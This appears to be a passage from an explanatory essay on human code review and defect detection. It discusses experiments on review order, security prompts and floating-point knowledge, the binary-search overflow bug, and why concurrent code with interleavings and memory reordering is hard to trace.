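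*Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 93 developers, most of whom had at least two years of professional experience. Each reviewed one or two changes to a small Java game. The researchers had planted defects and some maintainability problems, such as misleading names, in the code. Participants saw the tests first, the production code first, or only the production code. Those given both could switch between them at any time.

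| What reviewers saw | Defects found in production code | Defects found in tests | Maintainability problems found in production code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first | 28% | 40% | 8% |
| Production code first | 33% | 17% | 21% |
| Production code only | 28% | – | 18% |

The differences in the first column are small enough to be due to chance. Reading the tests first didn't help people find defects in the production code, even though the tests were supposed to help them understand it. It more than doubled the share of test defects they found, but they found fewer maintainability problems in the production code. Review times didn't differ significantly. The simplest explanation is that people read whatever comes first more carefully, and that reordering a review mostly shifts their attention.

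If that's right, the order matters in practice, and often nobody has chosen it. Spadini and colleagues also surveyed 103 developers about their review habits, and 15 of them mentioned that review tools list files alphabetically and that they tend to follow the list. Only 5% always began with the tests. One developer preferred to review production code first, saying that reviewers get sloppier the longer they go on.

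Splitting a large change into smaller ones should also reduce how much a reviewer has to keep in mind. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 12 developers and 16 graduate students reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files. Some of the lines added behaviour for an enemy in a game, and the others reorganised existing code. Half of the participants received all the lines as one change, and the other half received the two kinds of work as separate changes. The researchers had planted three defects.

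The group that reviewed the single change found 20 of 42 possible defects (48%), and the group that reviewed the split change found 17 (40%), which isn't a significant difference. Splitting seemed to reduce false alarms from six to one. I'd treat that as a promising result that needs repeating, because there were only seven false alarms in total and the study tested several other outcomes at the same time. One false alarm came from a participant who thought that only one class used a certain method, when other classes used it too. Only one of the 28 participants found the third defect, which looks like a blind spot shared by both groups.

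Neither experiment gives much reason to think that rearranging code will help people find many more defects. But both used small changes. If splitting helps mainly by reducing how much reviewers have to remember, it should help most with changes of many hundreds of lines, and 100 lines may be too few to show the benefit.

### Why 15% of comments is not a detection rate

People arguing about code review also cite a much lower figure than any of these. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a 2015 paper by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford of Microsoft, reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect. This is a share of comments, though it's easy to mistake for the share of defects that reviewers find.

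Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a blog post written in reply, correctly objects that the 15% figure isn't a detection rate, because it is a share of comments rather than of defects. Suppose a reviewer writes 20 comments and 3 of them identify different defects. The share of comments is 15% whether the code has 3 defects, and the reviewer has found them all, or 30, and the reviewer has found a tenth of them. Adding more remarks about names and layout would lower the share without changing how many defects the reviewer found.

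In the Lucent inspections, a similar share of the issues recorded at meetings, 18%, were defects that affected how the program worked. Another 60% concerned style or readability, and 22% led to no change. Porter and colleagues noted that they couldn't calculate a detection rate from these figures because nobody knew how many defects the code contained.

The blog post, though, overestimates the share of reviews with a comment about a defect. It argues that if reviews averaged four comments each, more than half would have one. Four comments at 15% each average 0.6 defect comments per review, but some reviews will have two or three, so fewer than 60% will have any. If each comment independently had a 15% chance of being about a defect, the share of reviews with at least one would be 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%. If defect comments cluster in the worst code, as seems likely, the share would be lower.

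The post also cites an estimate that reviewers find about one defect every ten minutes during their first hour of the day, provided they read slowly enough. Basili and Selby's professionals took about 18 minutes per defect when reading. At Lucent, reviewers typically found 12 defects and spent 22 hours per thousand lines, or nearly two hours per defect, including meetings. These speeds depend heavily on how many defects there are to find, and like the 15% figure, they don't measure how many defects the reviewers missed. The 15% figure does show that most review comments are about something other than defects. Those comments may be a good use of reviewers' time, but a long list of them doesn't show that anyone has checked whether the code works.

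### How far the experiments apply to everyday review

Most of these programs were tiny, and the largest had 365 lines. The reader had the specification and could hope to understand the whole program. In a large system, a defect may depend on code in a file that the reviewer never opens. Lott and Rombach point out that using small programs and student participants makes an experiment easier to control, but its results are harder to apply to professionals working on large systems.

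The programs were also unusually full of defects. Basili and Selby's text formatter had nine in 169 lines, or 53 per thousand, compared with the 12 per thousand that reviewers typically found at Lucent. Spadini and colleagues put in more defects than real code would have, because otherwise they would have needed many more participants. People who know there are defects and keep finding them have good reason to go on looking, whereas an ordinary reviewer may read dozens of correct changes in a row.

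Planted defects may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, depending on who invents them. This objection applies less to Basili and Selby, because all the defects in two of their four programs were mistakes the original programmers had made. But of the four programs, professionals found the largest share of defects in one of these two and the smallest share in the other.

The use of students worries me less than the other problems. Many of the experiments relied on them, as did later work such as Juristo, Vegas and colleagues' *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (2012). But Basili and Selby's professionals found 50% of the defects, more than one of their two student groups and less than the other. Across all 74 participants, years of experience correlated only weakly with the number of defects found (0.22), though experienced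 people found them faster. Individual differences were much larger, with some professionals finding every defect in a program and others finding none.

Familiarity with the code may matter more than general experience, and most participants in the experiments had never seen the code they reviewed. According to the Microsoft paper, developers considered 33% of comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% when the reviewer was seeing it for the third time. A useful comment needn't be about a defect, but the difference suggests that the experiments underestimate how many defects a regular team member would find.

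On the other hand, the participants often had far more time than a reviewer normally spends. Basili and Selby's professionals averaged two and three quarter hours per program. Spadini and colleagues' reviewers took six or seven minutes when they had both tests and production code, and found about 30% of the defects in the production code. The tasks were too different to say how much of the gap is due to time, but a figure of 50% or 60% for careful, methodical reading shouldn't be applied to a quick look.

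Studying reviews of real code avoids most of these problems, but nobody knows how many defects the code had before review. Porter and colleagues planned to follow the Lucent code through testing and into use, and to count the defects that turned up later. That gives a better estimate, but only long after the reviews, and some defects may never be found.

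## Which edge cases do readers miss, and why?

To find a defect that appears only in an edge case, a reader has to know the rule that makes the code fail, think of an input that triggers the failure, and trace that input correctly. A reader who fails at any of these steps will probably miss the defect, and the remedy depends on which step they failed at.

### A sum that doesn't fit

A well-known example comes from binary search, a method for finding a value in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle item, rules out the half of the list that can't contain the value, and repeats this with the other half. Joshua Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, a post on Google's research blog, described a defect in the version he had written for Java's standard library. Its main loop works like this:

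```java
while (low <= high) {
    int mid = (low + high) / 2;
    if (a[mid] < key)
        low = mid + 1;
    else if (a[mid] > key)
        high = mid - 1;
    else
        return mid;
}
```

Here `a` is the sorted list, `key` is the value to find, and `low` and `high` are the first and last positions where `key` could still be. The defect is in the line that calculates `mid`.

An `int` in Java has 32 bits and can hold whole numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. If a sum is too large, it wraps around to the bottom of the range, which amounts to subtracting 2^32, or 4,294,967,296. This is called overflow. Suppose a program is searching between positions 1,500,000,000 and 2,000,000,000 of a very long list:

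- `low + high` should be 3,500,000,000. That doesn't fit, so the result is 3,500,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −794,967,296.
- `mid` is half of this, −397,483,648, when it should be 1,750,000,000.

The two positions and their correct midpoint all fit in an `int`, but the sum of the positions is too large. In Java, the formula therefore gives −397,483,648, and the program stops with an error because no list has that position. In C, the consequences are unpredictable. The same formula would work in Python, where whole numbers can be as large as memory allows.

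Tracing the code on a short list never shows the overflow. With seven items, the positions run from 0 to 6, so `low + high` is at most 12. With n items it is at most 2(n − 1), so a search of the whole list can overflow only if n is greater than 2^30, or about 1.07 billion. (Bloch gives the limit as 2^30 or more, which is off by one.) General reasoning doesn't help much either, because a reader might rely on the mathematical rule that the average of two numbers lies between them, which fails in this line of Java when the sum overflows.

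The computer scientist Jon Bentley had tested his binary search and proved it correct before publishing it in his book *Programming Pearls*, but it had the same defect, which went unnoticed for about two decades. Bloch had attended a lecture where Bentley showed a class of new PhD students that most of their binary searches were wrong. Bloch's own version still spent about nine years in Java's library before it broke somebody's program. His original fix for C relied on behaviour that the C standard doesn't guarantee, and he changed it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

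Bertrand Meyer notes in Communications of the ACM that Bentley had called his own proof unfinished by some standards, because it didn't rule out errors such as "word overflow". So Bentley knew that sums could overflow, but he didn't connect this with the line that calculates the midpoint. He also had little reason to try a list of a billion items, which Bloch says was inconceivable in the 1980s. The code stayed the same as computers grew and lists that long became realistic.

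The usual fix is `low + (high - low) / 2`. In the example, this adds half of 500,000,000 to 1,500,000,000 and gives the correct midpoint.

### Attacks that reviewers recognise

Reviewers are more likely to see code that takes a number from a user than code that has to handle a list of a billion items. For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) had 146 people review a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' holidays. Among the participants, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers did not mention security beforehand. Each participant saw one of two versions, both of which failed to check something the user had entered.

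One version pasted the user's text directly into a database query. An attacker can enter a fragment of query language instead of an employee number, so that a condition meant to match one employee matches all of them. This attack, called SQL injection, is a textbook example.

The other version let employees buy days off and multiplied the number of days by a price without checking that the number was positive. If a day costs 20, an employee who buys −5 days pays −100, so the company owes them money.

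| | SQL injection | Negative number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after a warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

In the first review of the study by Braz and colleagues, the detection rate for the SQL injection was about three times as high. They report that developers were seven times as likely to find it, but that figure is an odds ratio.

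Multiplying −5 by 20 is easy, so poor tracing can't explain the low rate. More likely, reviewers can recognise SQL injection from the way the code looks, but have to think of the negative number themselves. Participants who found the SQL injection often said it was common and easy to notice, while those who found the other flaw mentioned habits such as always checking what users can enter. Still, the experiment compared only one flaw of each kind, and the two may differ in other ways that matter.

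The participants don't seem to have been careless. The researchers had also planted an ordinary defect that appeared only on an edge case, and 76 of the 146 (52%) found it. Those who found it were not detectably more or less likely to find the security flaw. People who often reviewed code did better on the security flaws, as did those who said they thought about vulnerabilities when writing code. Years of professional experience made no detectable difference.

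After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again. They didn't say what kind of vulnerability it was or suggest an input to try. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, compared with 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number. Eight people who never found the negative number said they had mistaken the ordinary defect for the vulnerability.

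Everyone who looked again had been warned, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look rather than the warning. The warning may also have narrowed people's attention, since nobody reported the ordinary defect for the first time in the second review. But people may have noticed the defect and not thought it worth reporting when the question was about security.

Reviewers may do worse in real reviews, even on familiar attacks. *SeRe* (2026), which presents a dataset of security-related code reviews, summarises a study by Yu and colleagues in which reviewers often missed SQL injection but frequently flagged race conditions. It also cites a finding that only 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, were about security. Like Microsoft's 15%, this figure is a share of comments, so it doesn't show what proportion of security flaws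 reviewers caught.

### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

A follow-up experiment tested the effect of instructions more rigorously by randomly assigning participants different instructions. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws. If it failed to save a new user to the database, it wrote the details of the query, including personal data, to a log file that other people might read. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can now break quickly.

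One group received no special instructions. The others were asked to focus on security, and two of them also had a checklist. The general checklist had 22 questions, some irrelevant to the code, while the tailored one had seven, all relevant. Both included questions that pointed to the two flaws.

| Instructions | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
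| Focus on security | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Focus on security, general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Focus on security, tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The log flaw is more of an edge case than the other flaw because it matters only when the database operation fails. The only person who found it without being told to look for security problems worked at a bank, where staff received warning emails about sensitive data in logs.

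The instruction defined a vulnerability but didn't explain what belongs in a log. The rise from 3% to 46% therefore suggests that many reviewers already knew enough to find the flaw but weren't looking for it. In the group without instructions, reviewers who missed the flaw most often said they had focused on something other than security. They said this after seeing the answer, when it's easy to believe one would have recognised the flaw, but the difference between the randomly assigned groups supports their explanation.

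MD5 was different because people who missed it most often said they lacked the knowledge or experience, even in the group told to focus on security. One participant with a checklist considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice. Another searched online to see how strong it was. Asking whether the code uses a secure method helps only if the reader knows which methods are secure or looks it up.

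Neither checklist made a detectable difference beyond the instruction, but this doesn't show that checklists are useless. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of 10 or 15 percentage points, and some participants ignored the list or read it only after finishing their review. Still, a list that points to the right place is clearly not enough for everyone, since 13 of the 41 people with the tailored checklist missed the MD5 flaw.

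Reviewers miss some vulnerabilities even when they are looking for them. In a 2013 experiment that Braz and colleagues cite, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection. None found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

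Given this last result, some reviewers in the other two experiments may have found more flaws partly because they were quicker to call anything a flaw, and the instruction to focus on security could have pushed everyone in that direction. Detection rates alone can't show whether this happened, so a team would also need the number of false alarms to decide whether the extra detections were worth the time.

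### What an earlier comment brings to mind

On most review sites, reviewers can see earlier comments. These might alert them to a kind of defect they would have overlooked, or distract them from other kinds. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested both possibilities with 85 developers. Each reviewed one of two Java changes with three planted defects, two of one kind and one of another. About half saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar defects.

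In one change, the comment pointed out that an input to a method could be `null`, a value that means "no object here". A Java program that tries to use `null` as an object stops with an error. A second defect of the same kind remained for participants to find. In the other change, the comment pointed out an edge case that made the code return a wrong value, and another edge-case defect remained.

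| Kind of defect in the comment | Found the other one, with the comment | Found it without the comment |
|---|---|---|
| `null` as an input | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Edge case with a wrong result | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |

The effect for `null` is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the groups were small. The difference for the other edge case could easily be due to chance.

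Spadini and colleagues interpret the comments as reminders, which help reviewers find defects they don't normally look for but add little for those they already consider. Another explanation is that the `null` comment was more specific. Someone who has read it can try `null` on every other input, but learning about one edge case may not help them find the next. For example, knowing that a function fails on an empty list doesn't help a reader think of trying a list with duplicates.

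The comment may also have changed how reviewers understood the specification. Some participants who missed the `null` defect said that they normally assume a method won't receive a wrong object. If the rest of the program guarantees this, failing to handle `null` isn't a defect. The comment gave reviewers the new information that `null` was a permitted input, as well as reminding them to check for it.

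The comments didn't clearly distract readers from the other kind of defect. Among those who saw the `null` comment, 14 of 21 found the edge-case defect, compared with 14 of 17 who saw no comment. Among those who saw the edge-case comment, 13 of 22 found the `null` defect, compared with 16 of 25. Both differences point towards distraction, but neither is statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

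Some readers who missed an edge case said they had forgotten to try it, and others had assumed the tests covered all such cases. The second explanation is a problem for any team that relies on both tests and review, because a reviewer who trusts the tests will overlook any input that the test writer overlooked.

### Rules that programmers don't know

Prompts can't help readers who don't know the rule. Arithmetic with decimals is a good example. Most languages store decimals as floating-point numbers, which have limited precision and follow an international standard, IEEE 754. The results usually look like ordinary arithmetic, but if `a` is 10,000,000,000,000,000, `a + 1.0` can equal `a`, because the usual 64-bit format isn't precise enough to store the difference.

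*Do Developers Understand IEEE Floating Point?* (Dinda and Hetland, 2018) surveyed 199 people who mostly wrote software for science and engineering. More than a third were PhD students and about a quarter were faculty. The main quiz had 15 statements about floating-point numbers, most with a snippet of code, and participants could answer "true", "false" or "don't know".

One question was whether `a == a` is always true. It isn't, because `a` can be NaN ("not a number"), the result of calculations such as 0.0 / 0.0. The standard makes NaN unequal to everything, including itself. Only 16.6% of participants got this right, and 76.9% got it wrong.

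This matters for functions like `average`. In Python, an empty list causes a visible error, but in C, a floating-point version would typically calculate 0.0 / 0.0, return NaN and carry on. A reviewer who expected an error would be wrong about what the program does next.

On average, participants got 8.5 of the 15 questions right and 4.0 wrong, and answered "don't know" to 2.3. Dinda and Hetland conclude that participants did only slightly better than chance, since guessing on every question would get 7.5 right. That's a little harsh, because people who answered "don't know" weren't guessing. Of the roughly 12.5 questions that participants did answer, they got 68% right, compared with 50% for guessing. But they still got about a third wrong, on arithmetic that many of them used in their work.

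Dinda and Hetland also describe participants as overconfident, but they inferred this from how rarely people chose "don't know" and didn't ask how sure they were. A shorter quiz about how compilers and processors speed up floating-point calculations supports their interpretation. Participants chose "don't know" more than two thirds of the time on that quiz, so they would admit ignorance when they noticed it. They seem not to have noticed their ignorance of basic floating-point arithmetic, perhaps because the arithmetic looks so familiar.

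Experience helped, but participants who had contributed to programs of over a million lines still got about four questions wrong. Formal training in floating-point arithmetic raised the average score by only about one question.

Dinda and Bernat later gave the same quiz to 352 people, just over half of them software engineers (*Comparing the Understanding of IEEE Floating Point Between Scientific and Non-scientific Developers*, 2021). The respondents averaged 10.0 correct answers. The table compares the two groups on some of the questions.

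| Question | Correct answer | 2018 group, right | 2021 group, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is `a == a` always true? | No | 16.6% | 44.0% |
| Is 1.0 / 0.0 something other than NaN? | Yes, it is infinity | 11.6% | 20.5% |
| Can `a + 1.0 == a` be true? | Yes | 54.8% | 73.3% |
| Is `((a + b) - a) == b` always true? | No | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Does a program get a warning by default when a result is NaN or infinity? | No | 69.3% | 73.9% |

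The later group may not be typical of software developers. The researchers advertised the quiz alongside the first paper, including in an online discussion of its results, so it probably attracted people interested in the subject, some of whom may have seen the answers.

Some participants who got the `a == a` question wrong may have known about NaN but not thought of it, because the researchers avoided mentioning NaN so as not to give the answer away. The question about 1.0 / 0.0 is better evidence of ignorance because it supplies the input, and 76.4% of the 2018 group still got it wrong.

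### Why the remedies differ

Reviewers can miss the same number of defects for quite different reasons. Let k be the share of reviewers who know the relevant rule, t the share of those who think of the right input, and s the share of those who then trace it correctly. The share who find the defect this way is

k × t × s.

Suppose k is 0.9, t is 0.3 and s is 0.8, so that most reviewers know the rule but few think of the input. About 22% find the defect, and a prompt that doubles t raises this to 43%. If k is 0.3 and t is 0.9 instead, the detection rate is again 22%, but even a prompt that makes everyone think of the input raises it only to 24%. These invented numbers show why a prompt that works well for one defect can do almost nothing for another.

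The floating-point quiz and the MD5 flaw provide the clearest evidence of people not knowing a rule. Some atoms of confusion do too, such as the leading zero that makes a number base 8 in C. These readers need to learn the rule, look it up or use a tool that already applies it. Asking them to be more careful won't help. Formal training helped only a little in Dinda and Hetland's survey, which suggests that a lecture or two isn't enough.

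The log flaw and the `null` defect are the best evidence that people can know a rule but not think to apply it, because a short prompt greatly increased detection. But the prompt has to be specific enough. Telling reviewers that the holiday code contained a vulnerability helped only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number. Asking them what happens if the number of days is negative would probably have helped far more, but whoever asks that has already found the defect. A standard list of inputs to try, such as zero, a negative number, an empty list and the largest possible value, might be a useful compromise. The security checklists in the 2022 experiment weren't lists of this kind, so their disappointing results are weak evidence about whether such a list would help.

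None of these review experiments recorded which inputs people tried in their heads, so they can't show how often someone thought of an input that would expose the bug but traced the code wrongly. Evidence of tracing mistakes comes from experiments that supply the input. Participants in Crichton and colleagues' study, for instance, still miscalculated or mixed up values. Running the code on the chosen input avoids these mistakes.

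Running the code would also show what 1.0 / 0.0 gives. But it wouldn't reveal that MD5 is insecure, because a program that uses MD5 works normally, and it would have exposed the bug in binary search only once someone tried a long enough list.

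## Why is concurrent code harder to simulate?

To trace concurrent code, a reader has to choose both an input and an order in which the threads' steps run, and there are usually far more orders than anyone could try.

### Losing an update

Suppose two threads each run `count = count + 1` on a shared counter that starts at 0. As with the ticket count, this takes three steps: load the value, add 1 to a private copy, and store the result. (Java splits it further. A teaching example from Eastern Michigan University lists four instructions for `++count`, because fetching the constant 1 is a step of its own.) The threads can take their steps in this order:

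| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Counter in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loads 0 | | 0 |
| 2 | | loads 0 | 0 |
| 3 | adds 1, gets 1 | | 0 |
| 4 | | adds 1, gets 1 | 0 |
| 5 | stores 1 | | 1 |
| 6 | | stores 1 | 1 |

If two threads each add 1 to a shared counter, and both read the old value before either writes a new one, the counter rises by only 1. Programmers call this a lost update. Both threads do their arithmetic correctly, so a reader who checks either one alone will find nothing wrong.

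When two threads each add 1 to a shared counter that starts at 0, each thread loads the value, adds 1 and stores the result. These six steps can interleave in 20 ways, and only two of them give the right answer, 2. In those two, one thread stores its result before the other loads the value. The other 18 lose an update. A program with this defect can still run correctly thousands of times, because the 20 orders aren't equally likely. Each thread's three steps take very little time, and the other thread is usually running other code.

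### Counting the interleavings

The figure of 20 comes from a general formula. If n threads take k steps each, there are nk steps in total, and (nk)! ways to arrange them if any order will do. But each thread has to take its own steps in sequence, and only one of the k! arrangements of those steps does that. Dividing by k! once for each thread gives

number of interleavings = (nk)! / (k!)^n.

| Threads | Steps per thread | Interleavings |
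|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 1,680 |
| 2 | 10 | 184,756 |
| 3 | 10 | about 5.6 trillion |

At one minute per interleaving, two threads of ten steps would take 128 days without a break, and that covers only one input.

Readers don't need to trace every order, because adding 1 to a private copy can't affect the other thread. Without that step, each thread has only a load and a store, which leaves six orders, two of which give the right result. But readers can leave out a step only if they know it touches no shared data, which may not be obvious in a large program. The formula also assumes that each thread has a fixed list of steps. If a thread contains a loop or a condition that depends on shared data, the other thread can change which steps it takes. For every order they do trace, readers also have to remember each thread's position and private values, and a single thread can already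 fill their working memory.

### Twenty increments that add up to 2

The computer scientist Mordechai Ben-Ari taught with a puzzle in which two threads, P and Q, each increment a shared counter ten times. The counter starts at 0, and the question is which values it can hold at the end. According to the slides *Concurrency, Intuition and Formal Verification*, Ben-Ari told his students for a decade that the answer was between 10 and 20.

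The upper limit is right, since no increment can add more than 1. The lower limit sounds right too. If the threads collide every time, each pair of increments counts as one, and ten pairs make 10. But the counter can end at 2:

| What happens | Counter in memory |
|---|---|
| P loads 0 for its first increment | 0 |
| Q completes nine increments | 9 |
| P stores 1, finishing its first increment | 1 |
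| Q loads 1 for its tenth increment | 1 |
| P completes its other nine increments | 10 |
| Q stores 2, finishing its tenth increment | 2 |

The argument for 10 is wrong because a collision can lose more than one increment. A thread that loads a value and stores its result much later erases every increment the other thread made in between. P's late store erases nine of Q's increments, and then Q's late store erases nine of P's.

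Finding this order by trial and error would be impractical. Even counting only loads and stores, each thread has 20 steps, so the threads can interleave in about 138 billion ways. Trying many of them also wouldn't prove that the counter can't end at 1. *Solutions for Exercise Class 2* (2024), from a course at the Technical University of Denmark, covers the same puzzle with five increments per thread, where the minimum is also 2. It advises proving the minimum with "invariants — not imagination!" An invariant is a statement that remains true however the threads interleave.

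One short proof that the counter ends at 2 or more starts from the fact that it is never 0 after the first store, because every store writes a loaded value plus 1. The last store overall is the tenth store by either P or Q. That thread had already stored nine times when it loaded the counter for its tenth increment, so it loaded at least 1 and stored at least 2.

Unlike tracing, this argument covers all 138 billion orders in a few sentences, but so does the incorrect argument for 10.

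### Results that no interleaving gives

In every ordering so far, each thread's steps run in the order they are written, and each store reaches memory before the next step begins. Computer scientists call this sequential consistency, but modern processors don't guarantee it.

The standard counterexample has two threads and two variables, both 0 at the start:

```
Thread 1        Thread 2
x = 1           y = 1
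r1 = y          r2 = x
```

Each thread writes one variable and then reads the other. Programmers have used this pattern to keep two threads from using a shared resource at the same time. Each thread sets its own flag to 1, checks the other thread's flag, and uses the resource only if that flag is still 0. If both threads read 0, they can both use the resource at the same time.

There are six interleavings:

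| Order of steps | r1 | r2 |
|---|---|---|
| `x = 1`, `r1 = y`, `y = 1`, `r2 = x` | 0 | 1 |
| `x = 1`, `y = 1`, `r1 = y`, `r2 = x` | 1 | 1 |
| `x = 1`, `y = 1`, `r2 = x`, `r1 = y` | 1 | 1 |
| `y = 1`, `x = 1`, `r1 = y`, `r2 = x` | 1 | 1 |
| `y = 1`, `x = 1`, `r2 = x`, `r1 = y` | 1 | 1 |
| `y = 1`, `r2 = x`, `x = 1`, `r1 = y` | 1 | 0 |

None of them gives 0 and 0. A reader who had worked through all six would have good reason to approve the code.

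*Relaxed Memory*, a set of course notes by Sewell and Flur (2026), gives test results from real hardware. On an x86 processor, the type in most PCs, both reads returned 0 in 14 of a million runs. On the Apple chip in an iPhone 7, they did so in about 7.1 million of 1.2 billion runs, or 0.6%. This was nearly 200 times as often as both reads returned 1, which is the result of four of the six interleavings. The testing tool is designed to make the threads collide, so these rates don't apply to ordinary programs, but they show that both reads can return 0.

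Both threads can get 0 because writing to memory is slow, taking about 100 processor cycles according to slides from the University of Washington. Instead of waiting, a processor puts the write in its own queue, called a store buffer, and moves on to the next instruction. It can read the writes in its own queue but not those in another processor's. In the example, thread 1 puts `x = 1` in its queue and thread 2 puts `y = 1` in its own. Each thread then reads the other's variable from memory before either write has arrived, so both get 0.

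None of this affects the results of a program with only one thread, because a processor checks its own queue before it reads from memory. Removing the queues would make programs slower, by 7 to 81% for a set of Java programs, according to measurements cited in another set of University of Washington slides. Processors instead provide an instruction called a memory barrier, which makes the processor empty its queue before going on. Putting a barrier between the write and the read in each thread makes the two zeros impossible again.

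Experts have missed this too. *Hardware Memory Models* (research!rsc, 2021) describes how the developers of the Plan 9 operating system moved it to Intel's Pentium Pro in 1997 and found that some of their code depended on the two zeros never occurring. An Intel engineer told them that earlier processors could in theory have produced the same result, but the Pentium Pro had longer queues and did so more often. Like the bug in Bloch's binary search, this one existed before the hardware made it likely to appear.

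Memory-ordering bugs still occur in current software. *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in the core of the Linux operating system. Each processor marked itself as done, then checked whether all the others were done, and reset a timer if they were. On PowerPC, two processors could each miss the other's mark, so neither reset the timer. The fix added a memory barrier between the mark and the check.

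Different processors also allow different results. Suppose one thread sets `x = 1` and then `done = 1`, while another waits until `done` is 1 and then prints `x`. According to research!rsc, a line-by-line translation of this code always prints 1 on x86 but can print 0 on ARM, the type of processor in most phones. The compiler may also reuse a value of `x` that a thread has already read instead of reading it again, which has the same effect as moving the second read earlier. A reviewer may therefore need to know the language's rules and the target processor to decide whether these few lines are correct.

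Most programmers can avoid the problem by using locks. Only one thread can hold a lock at a time, and any other thread that tries to take it has to wait. *x86-TSO* (Sewell, Sarkar and colleagues, 2010) discusses proofs that if a program's threads touch shared data only while holding the right lock, the program behaves on x86 as if its steps were simply interleaved. The reviewer can then ignore the queues, but only after checking that every access to shared data in the program is protected by the right lock.

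### What locks don't fix

If both threads must hold the same lock while they increment the counter, the second can't load it until the first has stored its result. That leaves only the two correct orders. But locks can cause deadlock, in which threads wait for each other forever. For example, one thread might move a booking from seat 1 to seat 2 and lock the seats in that order, while another moves a booking from seat 2 to seat 1 and locks them in the opposite order. If each thread locks its first seat before either locks its second, each will wait for the seat the other has locked.

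Locks can also protect too little. In this code for selling tickets, `left` is the number of tickets left:

```python
with lock:
    available = left > 0

if available:
    with lock:
        left = left - 1
```

Each thread holds the lock whenever it touches `left`, but releases it between the check and the sale. With one ticket left, two threads can both pass the check and sell it, leaving `left` at −1. This is an atomicity violation, in which another thread can run between steps the programmer meant to happen as a unit. A lost update is also an atomicity violation, but the ticket bug is harder to spot because a reader looking for a missing lock won't find one.

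The database program MySQL had a similar defect. One thread checked that a piece of status text existed and then printed it. If another thread removed the text between those two steps, the server crashed.

### How many steps real defects need

Real defects are usually simpler than the formula suggests, so a reader may have a chance of finding them even in a program of realistic size. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Lu, Park and colleagues (2008) examined 105 concurrency defects from MySQL, the Apache web server, the Mozilla browser and the OpenOffice office suite. For each defect, they looked for the smallest set of steps that would always trigger it when performed in a particular order.

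| What was enough to trigger the defect | Defects |
|---|---|
| One or two threads | 101 of 105 |
| At most four memory accesses (defects other than deadlocks) | 67 of 74 |
| At most four operations on locks or other resources (deadlocks) | 30 of 31 |
| Accesses to a single variable (defects other than deadlocks) | 49 of 74 |

Some of these programs run hundreds of threads. Concurrency defects often appear under heavy load. Lu and colleagues explain that this is mostly because a busy computer switches between threads more often, which makes it more likely that two threads will run in the order that triggers the defect.

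Gong and colleagues found much the same in 200 Linux defects from 2019 to 2023, of which 197 needed at most two threads. But 55 of the 200 also needed an interrupt, a signal from a device that makes the processor pause its current code and run other code. They didn't count that other code as a separate thread, but a reader still has to consider that it might run at almost any point.

Both samples probably make concurrency defects look simpler than they are, because the researchers relied on defects that somebody had already fixed and explained clearly. A defect that needs five threads and a dozen steps is harder to reproduce and explain, so it's less likely to have been included. Lu and colleagues argue that defects nobody reports or fixes are unlikely to matter as much, but a rare crash can go unfixed because nobody understands it. *Interests, Difficulties, Sentiments, and Tool Usages of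 Concurrency Developers* (Bagherzadeh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) examined some 157,000 questions about concurrency on the programming site Stack Overflow and found that irreproducible behaviour was among the hardest topics to get an answer on.

Even so, finding a defect requires checking far fewer possibilities than the total number of interleavings. Two threads with 100 steps each have about 9 × 10^58 interleavings. If a defect depends on two steps from each thread, there are 4,950 ways to choose the pair from each and six ways to order each set of four, which makes about 147 million possibilities. A computer could go through all of them, but a person still has to guess which steps matter.

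Once someone has found those steps, tracing them can be easy. One Mozilla defect was caused by two writes to the same variable. A thread started reading a file in the background, set `io_pending` to true, and then waited for it to become false. When the read finished, a function in another file set it to false. If the read finished too quickly, this happened before the original thread set the variable to true, and the thread then waited forever. Lu and colleagues call this an order violation, because the programmer assumed an order that the code didn't enforce. The fix was to swap two lines so that the thread set the variable before starting the read. Anyone shown the two writes could work this out in a minute, but a reviewer looking at the first file would see a sensible sequence of lines and no sign that the background read might finish before the next line ran.

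The steps can be even harder to connect when they involve different variables, as they did in 25 of the 74 defects that weren't deadlocks. In another Mozilla defect, one variable held some text, and two others recorded where the useful part began and how long it was. Each variable could be valid by itself, but the browser could crash if one thread displayed the text when another thread had changed only some of the three. To see this, a reader has to know that the three variables must match each other, which the code may not state.

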